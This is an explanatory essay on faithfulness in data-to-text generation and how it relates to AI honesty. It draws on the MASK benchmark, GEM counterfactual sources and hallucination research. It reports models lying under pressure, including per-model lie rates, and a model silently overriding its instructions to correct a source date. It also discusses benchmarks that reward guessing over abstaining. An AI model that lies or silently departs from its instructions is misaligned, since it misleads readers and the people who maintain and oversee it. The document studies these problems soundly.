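A faithful text must leave out true and useful information that its source lacks, and better models can't change that. For example, a system that has to be faithful to a list of Madonna's albums can't name her song "Material Girl", no matter how much about her songs was in its training data. The only remedy is to give the system a fuller source.

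## Is faithfulness to a table a form of honesty, and do the findings carry over?

The basketball template from the RotoWire tests got nearly all its checkable facts right, but it has no beliefs to express or hide, so it would be odd to call it honest. People do want assistants built on language models to be honest, and some AI companies name honesty as a goal. How much the results on tables matter for that goal depends on how faithfulness relates to accuracy and honesty.

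### Truthfulness, honesty and faithfulness

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties by comparing a system's statements with its beliefs and with the world. For every statement S:

- **Truthful:** if the system states S, then S is true.
- **Honest:** if the system states S, then it believes S.
- **Undeluded:** if the system believes S, then S is true.

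A system that is both honest and undeluded is also truthful. Someone who reports the temperature as 20°C because a broken thermometer wrongly shows it is honest but not truthful. A system that believes and states nothing has all three properties, so developers also need it to state true things when someone asks. Data-to-text generation needs coverage for the same reason, since a blank page would be perfectly faithful to the table.

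Faithfulness is judged against a source instead. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls a claim faithful to a document if a typical reader would agree that it is true "according to the given doc". If a clerk mistypes a runway's length in a database, a text that repeats the error is faithful to the database but wrong about the runway. A faithful text is therefore truthful about the world only if its source is correct.

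Evans and colleagues recommend truthfulness rather than honesty as the standard for AI, partly because people can check it without knowing what a system believes. They also worry that a rule requiring only honesty would encourage "strategic delusion", in which a system comes to believe whatever falsehood is useful to state. In practice, they would require systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such. Most incorrect facts in data-to-text generation fit this description, because the right value is in the input. The mistyped runway probably doesn't, since Evans and colleagues don't think a system should face sanctions for errors caused by misleading information from elsewhere.

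### How MASK separates lies from mistakes

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many tests said to test honesty actually measure knowledge. To separate the two, they wrote 1,500 prompts that give a model a reason to state something false, such as a request from someone who would benefit from it. They then asked about the same fact three times without the pressure, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. They treated a consistent answer to these neutral questions as the model's belief. They counted the model as lying if its statement under pressure contradicted this belief, and as inaccurate if the belief contradicted the facts.

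| Model | Accurate beliefs | Honest under pressure | Lied under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.6% | 27.5% | 21.5% |

In the remaining cases, the model evaded the question or had no consistent belief. A language model sorted the answers, and its final labels matched manual ones on 86.4% of a sample of 150.

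GPT-4o was nearly as accurate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but lied far more often. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score. This score is the share of prompts on which the model didn't lie, so it favours models with little knowledge. Llama 2 7B gets 78.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.4%, although Claude was openly honest much more often. When Ren and colleagues excluded cases without a consistent belief, the negative correlation weakened. It disappeared when they also ran each prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once. The evidence that larger models weren't more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were less honest. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so current models may lie more or less often.

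Faithfulness to tables behaves more like accuracy than like honesty in this respect, since larger models in the same family usually make fewer errors.

One category of MASK prompts resembles data-to-text generation. The prompt gives the model specific facts in private and encourages it to tell the user something different. For example, a model might receive a phone record with a battery life of 9 hours, along with instructions that make a longer battery life useful for a sale. If the model writes "15 hours", an annotator will mark an incorrect fact whether the model misread the record or misstated it on purpose. To find out which happened, a researcher has to compare the text with what the model writes from the same record when it has no reason to mislead.

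### Is a faithful report an honest one?

The argument against calling faithfulness to a table a form of honesty is that a system can be faithful without being honest. A template program has no beliefs and so can't lie, but it can get a perfect faithfulness score, so the score can't measure a disposition to say what one believes. A system that would lie to close a sale could also get a perfect score on weather records, because nobody in the test benefits from a false temperature.

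One argument that faithfulness to a table is a form of honesty starts from a definition. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) defines an honest act as one that gives another person good reason to trust the speaker to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. In conversation, this means following the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, such as being as informative as necessary, being clear, and not saying things without adequate evidence. Researchers already measure some of this in generated text. Calling Abilene's airport "the busiest in the region" without support breaks the maxim about evidence even if the claim is true, and leaving out the runway makes the text less informative than it should be. Data-to-text measures cover less of what Evans and colleagues call broad truthfulness, which also rules out misleading people with true statements.

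Nejati-Mehr and colleagues would still not call a template honest. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is acting on the assumption that something will happen. People rely on an alarm clock, but they don't feel betrayed when it fails. On their account, only something it makes sense to treat as a person can be honest or dishonest, and a tool can at most be reliable. They take no position on whether an AI system could ever be a person.

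A wrong dose in a nurse's handover report is equally dangerous whether a lie or a bug caused it. The distinction matters more for predicting what a system will do elsewhere. Faithfulness scores are evidence that a system can report a source correctly, which any honest reporter has to do, but they don't show whether it would still do so when a false report served its goals better.

The reader also needs to know that the text reports a particular source, such as a database. Otherwise the system seems to vouch for the facts itself. Dividing a system into parts can cause a similar problem. Evans and colleagues describe a company spokesperson who believes a statement that other staff know to be false. In a data-to-text pipeline, one stage could leave out a bad financial result and the next could faithfully put the rest into words. Evaluators therefore have to compare the finished text with the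 original source, not with the plan that the last stage received.

### Sources that contradict what a model has learned

When a source is true, a model can write a correct text by reading the source or by remembering the facts. The 2024 GEM competition, whose sources Lango and Dušek used to test their programs, helps to separate these because it has three versions of each source. Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, give these examples:

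- **Factual:** (Barack Obama, birth year, 1961)
- **Counterfactual:** (Lady Gaga, birth year, 1961), made by swapping in another entity of the same type
- **Fictional:** (Wonyer Lator, birth year, 4397), with names and values invented by a language model

Each source had between two and seven triples, either from WebNLG or newly collected from Wikidata. Crowd workers rated the texts from 1 to 7 for omissions, additions, grammar and fluency. The table shows the average ratings for additions in English, where a higher number means the text stays closer to the source.

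| System | Method | Factual | Counterfactual | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDFpyrealb | Rules | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | Rules, then a small T5 network | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.24 |
| SaarLST | Rules and the LLM Mixtral | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | Rules and the LLM Mistral | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | Fine-tuned Mistral | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 |
| OSU CompLing | Fine-tuned Llama 2 | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 |

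The five systems with a neural component lost an average of 0.45 points on counterfactual sources, while the purely rule-based system lost 0.08. The rule-based texts contained equally absurd facts, so the neural systems' drop probably doesn't come from workers marking down absurd claims.

But a conflict with stored knowledge explains little of the drop. Fictional sources don't contradict anything a model has learned, yet the five systems lost an average of 0.35 points on them. That leaves about 0.1 points for the contradiction itself. Most of the drop seems to come from unfamiliar names and combinations. Grammar ratings support this explanation, since they fell by an average of 0.36 on counterfactual sources, and a contradicted fact such as a birth year shouldn't make a model's grammar worse.

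The organisers also had four language models rate the same texts. On average, these judges rated the five systems only 0.15 points lower for additions on counterfactual sources than on factual ones, and 0.02 points lower on fictional ones. But Lango and Dušek's LLM judge marked many more additions in prompted Llama 3.3's texts when the sources were counterfactual than when they were factual. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the system and the judge.

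### A larger test with obscure facts

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, by Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, repeats the comparison with newer models and less familiar facts. The researchers took questions that native speakers had written about local Czech and Slovak topics and turned them, with their answers, into 1,023 factual sources. They then made 912 counterfactual and 912 fictional ones. Nine open models produced 102,492 texts, writing about each of the 2,847 sources in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, which has about 25,000 speakers.

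Each model also had to classify the sources as factual, counterfactual or fictional. The best model was right 54% of the time and the three smallest 33% to 36%, compared with about 33% for guessing. A model that can't distinguish a swapped fact from a true one has no basis for rejecting it, so many cases probably involved no conflict between the source and what the model had learned.

LLM judges rated the texts for faithfulness from 1 to 5. The main judge, Kimi K3, gave averages of 4.49 for factual sources, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for counterfactual ones. Scores dropped by 0.049 points for counterfactual sources and by 0.030 for fictional ones, so most of the drop remains when there is no stored fact to contradict, as in the GEM results. Scores varied far more by language, averaging 4.87 in English and 3.46 in Upper Sorbian.

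A second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, rated the same texts and put the counterfactual penalty at 0.177, more than three times the first judge's figure. If the researchers had used only DeepSeek, they could easily have concluded that models resist sources they disbelieve.

Kimi is the better judge. On 108 texts not used to tune the judges' instructions, its agreement with human ratings was a weighted kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.35 for DeepSeek. But Kimi has a bias that could affect this result. On the 648 texts that people rated, its scores were 0.35 points higher than theirs for factual sources but only 0.16 points higher for counterfactual ones. The difference of 0.19 is nearly four times the penalty.

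If Kimi had the same bias across all the texts, human raters would have scored the counterfactual ones slightly higher than the factual ones. This estimate isn't reliable, because Kochelka and colleagues deliberately included many poor texts in the human-rated sample. Still, the penalty for counterfactual texts is too small for us to know whether it is real. Adding one line to a judge's instructions could have a larger effect. When the researchers told DeepSeek which kind of source each text was based on, its ratings of counterfactual texts rose by 0.25 points and its overall agreement with people fell.

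They also told the generators to treat every triple as authoritative, even if it seemed false. If models had often been replacing triples that seemed false, this instruction should have raised the scores. Instead, the average fell by 0.012, and nearly half of the texts were identical to the originals.

This is good evidence that newer models usually report obscure facts as given, even false ones. It is weaker evidence about famous facts, which a model has seen many times and may be more likely to change back to the true version. The researchers also ran the models with little or no reasoning, and a model that reasons at length might detect more contradictions.

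### Is a silent correction honest?

Some models corrected their sources. One counterfactual triple dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote the true date, 1620, although it was told to use only the triples and keep all dates exactly as given. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because Kryl had not yet been born.

The text with 1620 is truthful but unfaithful, and it is honest by the definition in *Truthful AI* if the model believes the date. The correction helps a reader who wants to know when the battle took place, but not one who wants to know what the database contains, who is worse off. Whoever maintains the database also won't find out about the error.

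Nejati-Mehr and colleagues discuss an accountant who promises the boss to lie to the auditors about false accounts, and does so. Keeping the promise is honest towards the boss but dishonest towards the auditors. Similarly, a model that writes "2013" keeps its agreement with the developer but misleads anyone who reads the text as history. On their account, the purpose of the exchange determines which norms apply, so writing 2013 would be right in a summary of a database's contents but wrong on a museum label.

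An open correction, such as "The record dates the battle to 2013, but it took place in 1620," would serve both readers. The instructions ruled this out, and most faithfulness measures would count 1620 as an addition. They would therefore score the correction below a sentence that gives only the false date, even though the correction is more honest.

A silent correction is also risky because the model may be wrong. Suppose a database has 10,000 dates, of which 100 are incorrect. A model that fixes 80% of the incorrect dates but also changes 2% of the correct ones would remove 80 errors and introduce 198. If the model shows its corrections openly, a reader can see both dates and check. Silent correction is a bad policy for a system whose job is to report a source, even though it is sometimes more truthful.

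### From tables to documents

Chatbots work from documents more often than from tables. The definition of faithfulness stays the same, but it is harder to check against a document, which has no ready list of facts and may contain hedged or contradictory claims. A system that retrieves its own passages also has to decide which of them are relevant.

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a document test and a memory test. In the document test, LLM judges checked whether long answers were grounded in a document the model had received. In the memory test, models answered factual questions without looking anything up. The table gives the percentage of accurate answers for six of the models.

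| Model | Grounded in a document | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro recalled far more facts than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but kept to documents less well. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.28. Keeping to a source is evidently a different skill from recalling facts, so a model's good result with a table or document gives little reason to expect correct answers from memory.

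It is less clear whether skill with tables predicts skill with documents. GPT-4.1 is the only model that both Cheng and colleagues and Song and colleagues tested as a generator. It made errors in 11% of its short texts about general facts from Wikidata, but 54% of its answers about documents failed. The answers were longer and the judges were different, so the gap doesn't measure the difficulty of documents alone, but it does show that an error rate from short tables poorly predicts performance on longer tasks. Comparing several models on both tasks would show whether at least their ranking carries over.

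Detection methods also need to be tested again on new tasks. Si and colleagues tried language models as hallucination detectors on 12 sets of claims, including summaries and answers based on retrieved passages. GPT-4.1's scores ranged from 73.6 to 93.2, and o3's from 67.8 to 92.2. One reason may be that the errors differ. Summaries tend to distort the original subtly, whereas answers based on retrieved passages often ignore and contradict the passages. A detector that works well on hockey records may therefore miss many errors in a summary.

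### Questions without a source

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider questions that a model has to answer from memory, such as the date of someone's birthday. They prove that a model can make errors even if all its training data are true. Their proof compares generating statements with the simpler task of sorting valid statements from random errors:

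error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The term δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after the first stage of training. For birthdays, |V| ÷ |E| is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the model has no way to learn a birthday, its sorting error rate is close to one half, so the lower limit on its error rate is close to 1. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

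A table removes this cause of error by supplying the birthday, but a model can still make errors in processing the input. Kalai and colleagues asked models how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", a question that can be answered from the prompt alone. In each of ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", though the answer is 1. Mistakes like this are closer to the ones in weather forecasts, where a model has all the readings but combines them wrongly.

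They argue that hallucinations persist after further training because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 of the 40 right, and scores 70, although it has made 30 false statements.

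A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this. If a wrong answer costs *k* points and the chance of being right is *p*, guessing pays only when

p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k ÷ (1 + k)

With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. The guesser would score 70 − 90 = −20, and the cautious model would still score 60.

Kalai and colleagues argue this from incentives and didn't test it by training the same model under two scoring rules. But a similar incentive exists in data-to-text generation, where BLEU can favour a sentence with an invented name, as it probably did in Merimi and colleagues' experiment. A system that developers select for matching expected answers will tend to guess, with or without a source, so the lesson about scoring carries over in both directions.

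### What a table cannot test

Ordinary data-to-text tests don't pressure a model to deceive. This matters because models with accurate beliefs still lied under pressure in the MASK tests. A developer could get low error rates on weather, phone and hockey data without learning anything about how the system behaves when someone wants a false report.

Data-to-text tasks also mostly leave out doubt. A system is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the things it says with 80% confidence are true. But when a record gives a 70% chance of rain, the system can copy "70%" without judging how much it knows. The record also doesn't show how much depends on the answer. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe Norma, who has read a forecast of no rain and believes it. Bob asks her whether it will rain because he is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the wet. They argue that a flat "no" would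 be fine if he were deciding whether to take an umbrella, but less than fully honest here, because she knows that her beliefs are sometimes wrong and that he wouldn't want to rely on this one. A generated forecast of "no rain this afternoon" would be faithful to the record in both cases.

Tables test a simple kind of restraint, such as not guessing a missing unit, but the record shows that the unit is missing. When a question comes without a source, a model has to recognise a gap in its own knowledge before it can abstain.

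A further gap is claims about a system's own actions, such as "I ran the simulation", which no weather or sports record can confirm. Developers can fill part of this gap by logging the programs that the assistant runs. A checker can then use the log as the source and compare the claim with it, much as it would compare a sentence with a triple. Claims about intentions are harder to check because no log records why a model made a statement. After removing the pressure to lie, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statements had been true, and its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. They could check those answers only because they had already compared each statement with the model's beliefs.
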